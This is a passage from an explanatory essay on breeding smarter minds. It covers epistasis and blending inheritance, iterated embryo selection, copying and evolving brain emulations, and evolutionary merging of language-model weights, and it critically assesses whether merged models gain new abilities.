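MacKay's model leaves out epistasis, where the value of one part depends on the other parts present. Suppose two parent AI agents each have a planner, an executor that carries out the plans, and a memory. Each executor can read only its own planner's format. Parent 2 has the better planner and executor, parent 1 has the better memory, and both agents score 70. If an offspring takes each part at random from either parent, the results are as follows.

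| Planner and executor | Memory | Share of offspring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from parent 1 | Parent 1 | 1/8 | 70 |
| Both from parent 1 | Parent 2 | 1/8 | 60 |
| Both from parent 2 | Parent 1 | 1/8 | 80 |
| Both from parent 2 | Parent 2 | 1/8 | 70 |
| One from each | Parent 1 | 1/4 | 30 |
| One from each | Parent 2 | 1/4 | 20 |

The offspring score 47.5 on average, far below either parent, because half of them have an executor that cannot read the plans. But one in eight scores 80, higher than either parent.

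Biologists picture this problem as a fitness landscape. Each possible design is a place on a map, its fitness is the height of the ground, and neighbouring designs differ in one part. If the parts contribute independently, the landscape has a single peak, and a loop that keeps every improvement will reach it. Epistasis makes the landscape rugged, with several peaks separated by valleys. A loop that accepts only improvements cannot get from parent 1's planner and executor to parent 2's by changing one part at a time, because the first change lowers the agent's score by at least 30 points.

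Recombination can carry offspring across such a valley, but it can also leave them in it. In nature, most offspring that land there die or fail to reproduce. A developer can produce many offspring, test them and keep the best. In the example, 20 offspring have a 93% chance of including at least one that scores 80. Likewise, in Gilestro's simulations, producing many offspring and keeping the best recovered the gain on every landscape where random recombination lost fitness.

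In another of his simulations, 60 agents with 12 genes each evolved on a rugged landscape for 80 generations. Without recombination, they got stuck on minor peaks. Recombination can therefore be worth using despite epistasis, as long as the offspring are tested.

The number of tests can grow quickly, though. If two parents differ in ten matched pairs of parts, only one offspring in 1,024 will keep all ten pairs intact, and each further pair doubles the number of tests needed.

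A developer who knows which parts depend on each other can avoid most of this waste. If offspring always inherit the planner and executor from the same parent, the average offspring in the example scores 70, the same as its parents, and one in four scores 80. Programmers can often find such dependencies in ordinary code, but they are much harder to find among a neural network's skills. Gilestro notes that no one can yet measure how much two real skills depend on each other.

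### Blending inheritance

Recombination also works badly if it averages the parents' traits. Before biologists accepted Gregor Mendel's discovery of discrete inheritance, many believed that offspring were a blend of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used this idea against Darwin. Suppose an animal is born with a new trait that gives it a 16% advantage, and all its possible mates lack the trait. Under blending, its children have an advantage of 8%, its grandchildren 4% and its great-grandchildren 2%. The trait fades before selection can make it common.

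Under discrete inheritance, each child has an even chance of receiving the gene, and those who receive it have the full 16% advantage. Selection can then increase the number of carriers in every generation.

Blending also destroys variation in general. Averages of two unrelated parents have only half the variance of the parents, so the gains soon shrink to almost nothing, as in the earlier example of repeated selection with halving variance.

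Gilestro notes that the geneticist Michael Bulmer later found that Jenkin's argument fails even under blending inheritance if the same mutation keeps recurring, because new copies replace what blending dilutes.

Averaging can have the same effect on a rare ability in AI models. Gilestro considers a new model that learns from a limited sample of its parents' averaged outputs. With ten parents, the averaged outputs are ten times as likely to include a rare ability as the outputs of one parent chosen at random, but the ability appears only a tenth as often as in the outputs of a parent that has it. The two effects cancel, so adding parents does not help the ability survive. Adding parents does help if the developer takes each ability from the parent that has it most strongly, which requires a verifier to identify that parent.

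Weight merging is only loosely similar, because averaging two networks' parameters does not average their outputs.

### Predictions for AI systems

The theory predicts that recombination will help most when the parents' strengths are complementary and separable. Strengths are complementary if each parent can do something useful that the other cannot. They are separable if each still works when a developer moves it into another system. Two agents with equal scores may therefore be a good pair or a useless one, depending on whether they fail on the same problems.

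Recombination is also limited because it can only rearrange what the parents already have. In MacKay's model, two random genomes of 10,000 positions share about 2,500 bad ones, so no descendant can have more than about 7,500 good positions without a new mutation. Ten random founders share only about ten bad positions, which raises the limit to about 9,990. AI systems built from one base model are much less independent than random genomes, so even a large group of them may share many weaknesses.

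The ceiling applies to the parts, not directly to the problems a system can solve. If one agent can write proofs and another can search the literature, an agent with both skills may solve problems that neither parent could. Such combinations can make a fixed population much more capable, but they eventually run out too. Further gains then require new variation, such as training on new data or edits that introduce a new method. If a base model lacks a skill and later training hasn't supplied it, recombining the model's descendants will produce that skill only if it can be built from skills they already have.

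## Repeated selection applied to human minds: embryos and brain emulations

Researchers proposed repeated selection for human minds before there were AI agents to try it on. One idea is to breed human embryos in a laboratory for many generations. Another is to alter copies of an emulated brain and keep the most capable ones. Nobody has done either, and the two face different obstacles.

### Iterated embryo selection

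During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic usually creates several embryos and chooses one to implant. It can test a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait such as height or IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the typical number of embryos at about five, so choosing the one with the highest score gains little. Repeating the choice in every human generation would gain more, but five generations would take a century or longer.

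Carl Shulman described a way to avoid this wait in 2009, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, and developed it with Bostrom in a 2014 paper. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes their four steps, which are roughly these:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Extract stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
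3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to produce another batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Only embryos from the last batch would become children. At six months per generation, ten generations would take five years. A laboratory would need to do this only once, because it could then grow any number of embryos from the final cell lines.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the gains in IQ points, on a scale with a population average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

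| Selection | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best 1 in 10, for five generations | Less than 65 |
| Best 1 in 10, for ten generations | Less than 130 |

The first four figures are the expected maxima given earlier, multiplied by 7.5 IQ points, the standard deviation that Shulman and Bostrom assumed among one couple's embryos. The last two are upper bounds because they include a gain of 13 points for every generation, with no reduction for the variation that selection uses up. If the variance halved every generation, the total gain could not exceed about 44 points.

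Starting with many unrelated donors would preserve more genetic variation and reduce inbreeding, which brings harmful recessive genes together. But the more donors a laboratory used, the less related the children would be to the couples who raised them.

### What the large estimates assume

Shulman and Bostrom assumed complete knowledge of the genetic variants whose effects on intelligence add up. Their figure of 7.5 points implies that these variants explain half of the variance in IQ. Half of that genetic variance lies between siblings, which gives √(0.5 × 0.5) × 15 = 7.5. Less accurate scores give smaller gains, so the last column below scales the ten-generation bound in proportion.

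| Basis of the polygenic score | Share of IQ variance predicted | Gain from the best of 10 embryos | Upper bound for ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete knowledge of additive effects | 50% | 11.5 | 130 |
| Ideal score, judged from unrelated people | 33% | 9 | 106 |
| Ideal score, judged from siblings | 14% | 6 | 69 |
| An existing score | 4.9% | 3.6 | 41 |

The 33% comes from *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used studies of the general population. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, such studies can mislead because some picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families, whose children did better for social reasons. Comparing siblings removes most of this error, because siblings share a family background. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* takes its 14% from a large sibling study and treats it as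 the maximum for any score built by the usual methods. The same analysis gives the 4.9% for an existing score.

Companies already sell this kind of selection. In 2025 *How to Make Superbabies* estimated the gain from Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. The lower figure is plausible, but if the sibling estimate is right, a gain of 7 points would take about 16 embryos even with an ideal score, and few couples have that many.

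Repeated selection would rely much more on the score than a single round does. Nobody could measure the intelligence of an embryo in the third or seventh generation, so the score would be the only basis for selection throughout, and its errors would accumulate. The variants in a score are often just markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that affect the trait. Each round of crossing can separate a marker from the variant it was inherited with, so the score would become less accurate as breeding went on.

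Some of the errors are also poorly understood. A genetic variant can be linked to cognitive ability through its direct effect on the person who carries it, or through relatives, for example through the home that parents provide. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* cites a 2022 analysis of UK Biobank, a large British research database, that found a correlation of −0.59 between the direct effects and the associations through relatives. Nobody has a convincing explanation for this. A score based on the general population mixes both in unknown proportions, but only the direct effects matter when choosing between embryos.

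The estimates also assume that genetic effects keep adding up. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, another of the study notes on Bostrom's book, one reader objected that geneticists overlook epistasis between genes. Others replied that additive effects explain most of the inherited variation in traits like height. The objector granted that evolution probably favours genes that work independently, since sexual reproduction keeps putting them in new combinations. This is decent evidence for additivity among people who exist today, but additivity may not hold after ten generations of selection, which would produce genomes unlike any of theirs.

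If IQ is normally distributed, the highest among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be about 200. An average person with 130 extra points would score 230, but IQ tests compare people with a reference population, and there is no one to calibrate such a score against. Bostrom concluded more cautiously that the average person produced this way might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent human in history. Breeders of chickens and maize have pushed traits far beyond their original range, so a large gain is possible, though fast-growing chickens also have weak legs and hearts. A gain of 65 points, half the upper bound, would still give an average IQ of 165, which fewer than one person in 100,000 reaches today.

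### Making sperm and eggs in the laboratory

Iterated selection also requires a reliable way to turn human stem cells into sperm and eggs. Science News reports in *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* that the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi did something similar in mice by reprogramming cells from the tails of two males. The resulting pups were healthy and fertile.

Progress with human cells has been slower. George Church's lab got human stem cells about two-thirds of the way through meiosis, the cell division that produces sperm and eggs (Center for Genetics and Society, *George Church's lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a dish*). In July 2026 the company Conception announced that it had grown primary oocytes, the immature cells that develop into eggs, from a blood sample. The company turned blood cells into stem cells and grew the oocytes inside miniature ovaries, according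 to Langtree (2026), *Conception Grows First Early Human Eggs From Stem Cells*. A breeding programme would need mature eggs, working sperm and a process reliable enough to repeat ten times.

In 2025 Paula Amato and colleagues made human eggs by another method, replacing an egg's nucleus with one from a skin cell. Hayashi told Science News that the method was "too inefficient and high risk" for clinical use at present. It also uses up one existing egg for every new one, so it would not supply the large batches that selection requires.

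Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*. Even if the whole procedure were ready that year and ten generations of selection took five more years, the first children would be born around 2039 and turn twenty around 2059.

The delay matters because some researchers hoped iterated selection could affect whether advanced AI turns out safe. In *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had worked, suggested that it might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to raise human intelligence enough to have that effect. MIRI could not tell whether the effect would be good or bad, since more intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

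### Copying emulated engineers

An emulated mind would not need twenty years to grow up. Its operators could copy an adult, complete with that person's education and experience. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 contribution to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman asked what would happen if a company that had developed emulations copied its own engineers. (A hard takeoff is another name for a fast one.)

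In Shulman's account, the turning point comes when running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one. A few thousand human engineers have brought the technology to that point and are still making progress. The company can then scan the best of them, run the emulations at high speed while they learn any fields they don't know, and copy the trained emulations. Hardware replaces skilled people as the limit on research. With a large share of a country's data centres, the company could run millions of expert engineers at once.

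This is a single round of very strong selection, and every copy has the chosen engineer's full advantage because copying does not reshuffle anything. The copies might also cooperate unusually well, a possibility Shulman explored in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*.

The engineers then work on making emulations cheaper to run, so that the same hardware can hold more engineers. Shulman expressed the feedback in one equation:

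ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on the problem so far, and h is the amount of hardware. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as knowledge accumulates. In this equation, knowledge grows each year by the number of researchers at work.

Suppose that humans have put in 10,000 researcher-years and that the company can run a million emulated researchers. The new workforce matches the entire previous effort in under four days. What happens next depends on how much the extra knowledge improves efficiency:

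- If doubling the knowledge doubles efficiency, the number of researchers doubles every 2.5 days for as long as the pattern holds.
- If doubling the knowledge raises efficiency by only 41%, the first doubling of the workforce takes about 7 days, the second 15, the third 29 and the fourth 58. After a year the workforce is 51 times its original size and its growth is slowing.

With hardware for only 10,000 researchers, everything would take a hundred times as long. This is why Shulman argued that a large hardware base could turn modest progress into an explosion. In these examples, though, more hardware only speeds up the growth, and the returns to research determine whether it accelerates or fades. Shulman quoted Hanson's expectation that engineers would easily find the first few orders of magnitude in efficiency, after which gains would quickly become hard to find, which is closer to the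 second case. The equation also treats a million copies as a million times as productive as one, although copies of the same person may have the same ideas and have to wait for the same experiments.

Shulman thought a project could get the hardware. A government might provide it or take over the project. A private company could have its emulations write books, music and games to sell online, or it could secretly approach billionaires who owned data centres.

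### Running evolution on emulations

In Shulman's model, emulations become cheaper and more numerous, but each is only as intelligent as the person scanned. Alex Mennen has argued that emulations could surpass that level by running an evolutionary algorithm on themselves. The algorithm would alter copies of an emulated brain and select among them using a test of general intelligence. No one would need to understand how neurons produce intelligence. Emulation itself requires only a good model of neurons, a sufficiently detailed scan and enough computing power.

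Hanson reached a different conclusion in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of emulated people. He argued that brains are fragile under random changes and that we understand them too poorly to choose helpful ones, so nearly every change would do harm. Mennen replied that brains are surprisingly resilient. People can function with serious brain damage or even after surgeons remove half of the brain, and electrical stimulation can improve performance on some narrow tasks. In their discussion, Hanson was not very confident that evolution would fail, but he doubted that the resulting improvements would change emulated society dramatically.

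The disagreement is partly about how much an average random change would lower ability. If the average drop is three standard deviations, the best of a thousand altered copies will be only 0.24 standard deviations better than the original. If it is half a standard deviation, the best will be 2.74 better. Mennen's examples support the milder assumption, but they show that brains can survive damage, and a brain might tolerate thousands of changes without any of them making it more intelligent. Electrical stimulation is better evidence because it at least improves something.

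The method would also create many damaged minds, and Mennen expected this to affect who took part. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so they would attract people willing to take risks. Of those people, only the ones who were not horrified by making broken copies of themselves would continue. The process could therefore begin with people less cautious than average.

### The time needed to test a mind

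An IQ test takes a couple of hours, but finding out whether someone is a better scientist may take years. Faster hardware shortens the test in real time, but the emulation still experiences its full length. Each round of selection therefore takes at least that experienced length divided by how much faster than a human the emulation runs.

| Test | At human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
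| IQ test | 2 hours | 7 seconds |
| Research project | 1 year | 9 hours |
| Training in a new field, then research | 5 years | 44 hours |

At a thousand times normal speed, twenty generations of emulations, each tested for one subjective year, would take about a week. But running one emulation that fast takes roughly as much hardware as running a thousand at normal speed. Testing a thousand candidates at once would therefore take enough hardware to run a million emulations at normal speed. With a thousandth of that hardware, each generation would take a year.

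Short tests would save most of this time, and earlier calculations suggest that a quick, rough test can work better than a slow, accurate one. Quick tests are riskier with altered brains, because a copy might perform brilliantly for two hours and become unstable after three months. People with brain injuries often need months to recover, so testing a copy immediately after a change could also lead to rejecting one that would have adapted.

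### How selection could change values

The same brain produces a person's intelligence and values, so a change that improves one may alter the other. If a selection process keeps a single winner each generation and tests only for ability, traits such as compassion will drift at random. Random steps add up with the square root of their number, so after twenty generations compassion would typically have moved about 4.5 times as far as in one. If the changes that raise ability also tend to reduce compassion, the steps add up in the same direction, and the shift after twenty generations is twenty times the shift in one.

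Mennen considered this the main danger and suggested two precautions. One is to wait a long time between generations, so that the improved minds can work out how to limit further changes in their values. The other is to stop after a modest gain and have the more intelligent emulations work on safe AI. Either would slow a project, and a less careful competitor could overtake it. Mennen therefore preferred strict regulation of emulation technology, or a monopoly on it, to wide availability.

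Embryo selection could change values as well, because genes that affect intelligence may also affect personality. Bostrom suggested that some governments might deliberately select for obedience. Those changes would at least become visible as the children grew up, and their upbringing would also shape their values.

### The two proposals and the five premises

| Premise | Embryos | Emulations |
|---|---|---|
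| Variants differ in ability | Yes, siblings differ naturally | Only after changes, most of them harmful |
| A test finds the better ones | Weakly, from DNA alone | Yes, if the test is long enough |
| Strengths can be joined | Yes, through sexual reproduction | Unknown |
| Gains continue | Until the donors' useful variants run out | While some changes still help |
| Generations are quick and cheap | About six months each, then twenty years to grow up | Seconds to years, depending on the test and hardware |

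Recombination is clearly easier with embryos than with brain emulations. Sexual reproduction already combines human genes, but no one knows how to combine two brains. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's reason for doubting that knowledge could be transferred directly between brains, which is that each brain represents concepts in its own way. Two altered copies of the same brain would still share most of their structure, so it might be possible to apply the useful changes from both to a third copy. Those changes could interact badly (epistasis), so the result would need testing.

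Improvements would compound faster with emulations than with embryos. One reader of *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine, but each improved generation of people would need two decades to grow up before it could contribute. An improved emulation could start work on the next generation immediately. It would also rely less on random changes if it learned enough about brains to design better ones.

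But emulation may come too late to matter. In 2014 Bostrom noted that no one had emulated any brain, not even that of a roundworm with 302 neurons. He cited a study that estimated the necessary technology would arrive around the middle of the century, with wide uncertainty. He also thought partial success could help researchers build AI modelled on the brain before anyone had a complete emulation.

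## Merging the weights of language models

Developers routinely merge language models, something nobody knows how to do with human brains. The models are usually fine-tuned from the same base model, meaning that each was trained further on a narrower kind of task. Merging them takes only arithmetic on their parameters, also called weights, and no further training.

### How one merge works

The simplest merge averages each parameter across the parents:

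merged weights = λ × parent 1 + (1 − λ) × parent 2

A λ of 0.5 gives the plain average. Averaging tends to weaken what each parent learned. If fine-tuning moved a parameter by 1.0 in one parent and did not change it in the other, the parameter moves by only 0.5 in the average.

Task vectors avoid this. A task vector is a model's fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, so it lists every change that fine-tuning made. The developer multiplies each task vector by a coefficient and adds it back to the base:

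merged weights = base + λ₁ × task vector 1 + λ₂ × task vector 2

The coefficients do not have to add up to 1, so both sets of changes can keep their full strength. They can also be negative. Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging* (2026), explains that subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text makes the base model's output less toxic.

Changes from different parents can still conflict. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method that drops many of the conflicting changes:

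1. In each task vector, keep the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and set the rest to zero. This barely affects how well each model performs.
2. For each parameter, add up the changes that remain. The sign of the total decides whether the merged change will be positive or negative.
3. Average the changes that have the chosen sign and ignore the others.

Suppose a base model has three parameters, and developers fine-tune one copy on maths and another on Japanese. In this example, TIES keeps the two largest changes in each task vector.

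| Model | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Maths parent | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Japanese parent | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Average of the parents | 2.55 | 1.45 | 3.1 |
| Base plus both task vectors | 3.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| TIES | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The maths task vector is (+1.0, +0.1, +0.6) and the Japanese one is (+0.1, +0.8, −0.4). Averaging roughly halves the main change from each parent. Adding the task vectors restores those changes, but in the third parameter +0.6 and −0.4 mostly cancel, leaving +0.2. TIES first drops the two changes of 0.1. Because the third parameter's sum is positive, it then keeps the +0.6 and ignores the −0.4. If that −0.4 was important for Japanese, the merged model will be worse at Japanese than the Japanese parent.

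Such losses can be large. Yadav and colleagues merged specialists built on T5-large, an older language model. The specialists had a mean score of 88.8% on their own tasks, compared with 76.9% for the TIES merge and 59.6% for a merge that simply averaged their weights. A single model trained on the data for all the tasks reached 88.1%, so the losses came from merging rather than from a lack of capacity in the network.

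A related method, DARE, randomly deletes some of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes half of the changes, it doubles the others.

Developers can also stack layers from different models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so a new model might use the first twenty layers of one parent followed by the last fifteen of another. Each layer keeps its original weights but may receive input unlike any it received in training, so stacked models often produce nonsense.

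### Why parents usually need a common base model

The order of the units in each layer of a network is arbitrary. In one network, unit 1 might respond to dates and unit 2 to place names, while a separately trained network might have them the other way round. Averaging the two networks' weights then gives two units that each respond to a mixture of dates and place names.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent arrangements of its units. A single layer of ten units has about 3.6 million. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost certainly have different arrangements. Fine-tuned copies of one base model largely avoid this mismatch, because the base model's training gave each unit a role and fine-tuning seldom changes it.

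Researchers check whether two models are compatible by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring the error, or loss, along the way. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse parent. If there is no barrier, any mixture of the two is at least as good as the worse parent. Song and Zheng also give an upper limit on the harm from plain averaging, for parents that have finished training:

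loss of the average − average loss of the parents ≤ (K / 8) × (distance between the parents)²

K measures how sharply the loss can curve. The limit quadruples when the distance doubles, and it is low for fine-tuned relatives because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance.

Language models can be merged without a common base. Software can match up the units of separately trained networks before averaging their weights, and stacking does not average weights. But the most successful merges have used parents with a common base.

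### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Early merging relied on trial and error. Sakana AI (2024), a Tokyo company, reports that its researchers tried to merge Japanese and maths models by hand and could not find a good recipe. They then automated the search. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, describe the method, which for their main model worked as follows:

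1. Choose the parents. The researchers used one Japanese model and two English maths models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.
2. Describe a merge with a few numbers. Each parent had two, one for the share of its changes to keep and one for how strongly to apply them, which made six in all.
3. Generate a small group of recipes and build the merged model for each.
4. Test every merged model on 1,069 maths word problems in Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.
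5. Generate the next group of recipes near the ones that scored best, and repeat.
6. After 1,000 merges, take the highest scorer and test it on 250 new problems.

The algorithm's default group size is nine when there are six numbers to search, so the search ran for about 110 generations. Each generation was a set of recipes for merging the same three parents, and no merged model became a parent.

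The winning merge solved 52.0% of the new problems, compared with 30.0% for the best parent. Much of the gain came from the search, since merges with standard settings scored between 0% and 35.2%. Fine-tuning the parents individually on the same 1,069 problems reached at most 43.2%.

The researchers then searched for a way to stack layers from the merged model and the Japanese parent. They listed all 64 layers three times, and the search switched each of the 192 entries on or off. It also adjusted the strength of the signal passed between layers, and accuracy fell by more than 20% without this adjustment. The resulting model had 10 billion parameters and scored 55.2%.

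### Later systems

In *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) introduced M2N2, a method in which merged models can become parents of further merges. They started from a maths specialist and a specialist in using websites, both based on Llama 2 7B. M2N2 keeps an archive of 15 models. At each step it picks two of them, a mixing ratio and a point at which to split the list of parameters. A new model that is 70% parent 1 before the split is 70% parent 2 after it. The new model enters the archive if it beats the worst model there.

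The fitness test used 1,319 maths problems and 100 online shopping tasks. Models that solve the same problem share the credit for it, so a model that solves a problem alone gets three times as much credit as it would if two others also solved it. This keeps unusual models in the archive. M2N2 is also designed to pair each model with one that succeeds where it fails. In this experiment, the pairing rule raised the average score only from 63.0 to 63.5, which is less than the variation between runs.

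*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) merged ten 1.5-billion-parameter models, each fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B on a different kind of data. A recipe consists of ten coefficients between −1 and 1, one for each task vector. Using the recipes tried so far, EvoGM trains a small neural network to turn low-scoring recipes into better ones. At the end of each round, the ten best merges replace the parents. The fitness test for each task generally had 200 questions.

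*Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MERGEvolve, a method that first merges ten fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2b, giving more weight to those that do best on the target task. It then improves the merged model with an evolution strategy, testing ten randomly altered copies on 200 questions in each of ten rounds. The final model can therefore contain changes that no mixture of the original ten models could produce.

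The Darwin Family is a set of merged models from the Korean company VIDRAFT. *Darwin Family* (Kim, Hong et al., 2026) describes a merging recipe of 14 numbers that set, for example, how much each parent contributes to different types of layer. The search for a good recipe also uses a diagnostic that estimates which parts of each parent matter most for reasoning. It screens recipes with an approximate score that takes little compute, then builds models from the most promising ones and tests them on reasoning benchmarks. The main model's parents were Qwen3.5-27B and a version of it fine-tuned on reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The search took about five hours on one data-centre GPU.

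The table shows results on questions outside the fitness tests, except for EvoGM's average, which includes both kinds, and possibly Darwin's.

| System and test | Merged model | Best parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI, maths in Japanese | 52.0 | 30.0 |
| M2N2, average of maths and shopping | 63.5 | 47.6 |
| M2N2, maths only | 40.2 | 74.2 |
| M2N2, shopping only | 86.8 | 88.9 |
| EvoGM, tuned for school maths | 43.4 | 32.5 |
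| EvoGM, one merge for eight tasks | 38.0 | 40.5 (best parent for each task) |
| MERGEvolve, science questions (ARC-C) | 69.7 | 57.3 |
| MERGEvolve, competition maths (MATH) | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| Darwin, graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Darwin, general knowledge (MMLU) | 77.6 | 78.2 |

### Whether merged models exceed all their parents

A single search can produce a model that beats every parent on the test it was tuned for. When Jiang and colleagues ran a separate search for each of eight tasks, EvoGM did so on six. MERGEvolve did so on 11 of 12 tasks and tied on the other.

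It is much harder for a merged model to beat every parent at every task. M2N2's merged model was the best all-rounder, averaging 63.5, but its maths score was little more than half the maths specialist's. Sending each question to the right specialist would have averaged 81.6. EvoGM's single merged model for eight tasks also fell short of the best parent for each task.

Some of the gains are also small enough that they could be luck. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so Darwin's lead of 0.7 points amounts to between one and two questions. Kim and colleagues averaged 30 runs, which reduces the randomness in the answers but doesn't make up for having so few questions. They also chose the final merge by its results on reasoning benchmarks. If GPQA Diamond was one of those benchmarks, the winning score is probably a little too high. When they switched off the diagnostic and relied on evolution alone,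 the merge scored 84.4, below both parents.

EvoGM is a clear example of selecting a merge that scored well by luck. On the MMLU-Pro questions used for selection, its merge scored 42.9% and the best parent 38.6%. On new questions, the merge scored 22.4% and the parent 23.2%.

### Whether merging creates ability or only gathers it

Sakana AI's model had the largest gain because its test required both maths and Japanese. An English maths model could get the right number and still fail because it reasoned in English. In Abrantes and colleagues' tests, an earlier version of one of the maths parents solved 74% of similar problems in English, so the merged model's 52% in Japanese doesn't show that it was better at maths than its parents. Merging combined their skills in one model, much as the Fisher–Muller effect combines useful genes, and this let the model solve maths problems in Japanese, which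 none of its parents did well.

The same merged model also outperformed its parents at reading comprehension, which nobody had selected for. On JSQuAD, a Japanese reading comprehension test, it scored 89.5, compared with 73.9 for the Japanese parent and 84.6 for the better maths parent. This improvement is harder to explain as a combination of the parents' skills, but it may still come from combining one parent's Japanese with another's skill at extracting an answer from a text.

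MERGEvolve's random changes could in principle add something the parent models lacked. On MATH, the best parent scored 14.3%, a weighted average of the parents scored 13.1%, and random search starting from the best parent scored 12.9%. Merging followed by random search scored 15.45%, so the two steps seem to work better together, although the lead over the best parent is only about 12 problems in 1,000. Ten different parents gave results 13.6% better than ten copies of the best one, which supports the prediction that recombination works best with complementary parents.

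Wang and colleagues also tested directly for new abilities by checking how many of the problems that all ten experts had failed the final model could solve. It solved 13.95% of them on ARC-C, 9.46% on MMLU, 7.81% on MMLU-Pro, 6.32% on DROP (a reading test) and 2.26% on MATH. They concluded that MERGEvolve generates abilities absent from the original experts.

MERGEvolve does not compare these shares with chance. ARC-C questions usually have four options, so ten models guessing at random would all miss 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of the questions. An eleventh model that also guessed would get 25% of those right. The baseline is also 25% for MMLU, and about 10% for MMLU-Pro, which usually has ten options. MERGEvolve's results are below these baselines on all three benchmarks. The results do not rule out some new ability, but the simplest explanation is that the final model tends to repeat its parents'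 mistakes and occasionally picks a different answer.

Abrantes and colleagues point out a similar effect in handwritten digit recognition. If twenty models guess at random, at least one will give the correct label for 87.8% of the images, since the chance that all twenty miss is 0.9²⁰. A population's joint score may therefore be a poor measure of what its members can do.

Guessing rarely works on MATH, because its problems are not multiple choice. But a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. If every expert solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of attempts, all ten will fail about 60% of these problems, and one more attempt at each by any of them will solve 5% of the failures. An average success rate of 2.26% on the failed problems would therefore reproduce MERGEvolve's result without any new ability.

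Such rates are plausible, since in Iyengar's data on MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could still solve nearly all the problems it had failed ten times. The number of problems involved is also small. The best expert solved about 143 of the 1,000 test problems, so at most 857 went unsolved by all ten experts, and 2.26% of 857 is about 19.

Rerunning the experts on the problems they failed would give a proper baseline. If the models always choose their most likely next word, a rerun will produce the same answer, but adding slight random noise to an expert's weights would also provide a baseline. A stronger test would be to give every model a hundred attempts at each problem. If the merged model solved a problem on half of its attempts and no parent ever solved it, that would be good evidence of new ability.

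Kim and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own system, Darwin. They write that it reorganises abilities its parent models already have, and that merging cannot supply a skill both parents lack.

### Where developers use merging

Merging is most common among developers of open models. According to Crisostomi, about 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, are merges. A developer can combine published models without access to the training data, which companies often keep private, and simple merges may not need a GPU.

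Searching for a recipe takes more computation because every candidate needs testing. Crisostomi estimates that Sakana AI's search would take 62 days on one high-end consumer graphics card. MERGE³, a faster method from the thesis, tests 175 merges on 100 problems each and uses statistics to estimate their scores on the full set. It takes 21 hours, but its best merge solved 42% of the Japanese maths problems, compared with 49% for Sakana AI's model.

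Companies that train their own models also use merging, often in simpler forms. A developer typically fine-tunes a model several times with different settings and keeps the best version. Averaging the versions, a technique known as a model soup, often gives a better model than any one of them. Crisostomi writes that companies often use this technique to produce their best models. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta similarly averaged models trained on different data or with different settings at several stages of post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

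Developers can also average successive snapshots of one model during its initial training. This can speed up early training or replace the usual practice of gradually reducing the size of the training steps. Merging can repair side effects of fine-tuning too. If a model trained heavily on robotics has become worse at following instructions, merging it with its base model can restore some of that skill.

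Crisostomi nevertheless considers merging task specialists less relevant to single frontier models than to families of open ones. Developers train the most capable models as generalists, on broad mixtures of data, human preferences and tool use, so there may be no separate maths or coding specialist to merge. Open models already have thousands of fine-tuned versions that share a base. Crisostomi expects merging to remain useful for larger variants, such as reasoning, multilingual or safety-tuned versions of the same model. A lab that wanted to breed its best generalist would first have to train such variants, making each generation slower and more expensive.

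## What happens when models are merged generation after generation

Merging can drive a breeding loop only if the gains continue over many generations. The merging systems described so far are a weak test of this because their models learned no new skills between merges. Gilestro ran the most direct test, in which language models learned new skills, merged, and passed the results on for six generations.

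### Single merges and routing

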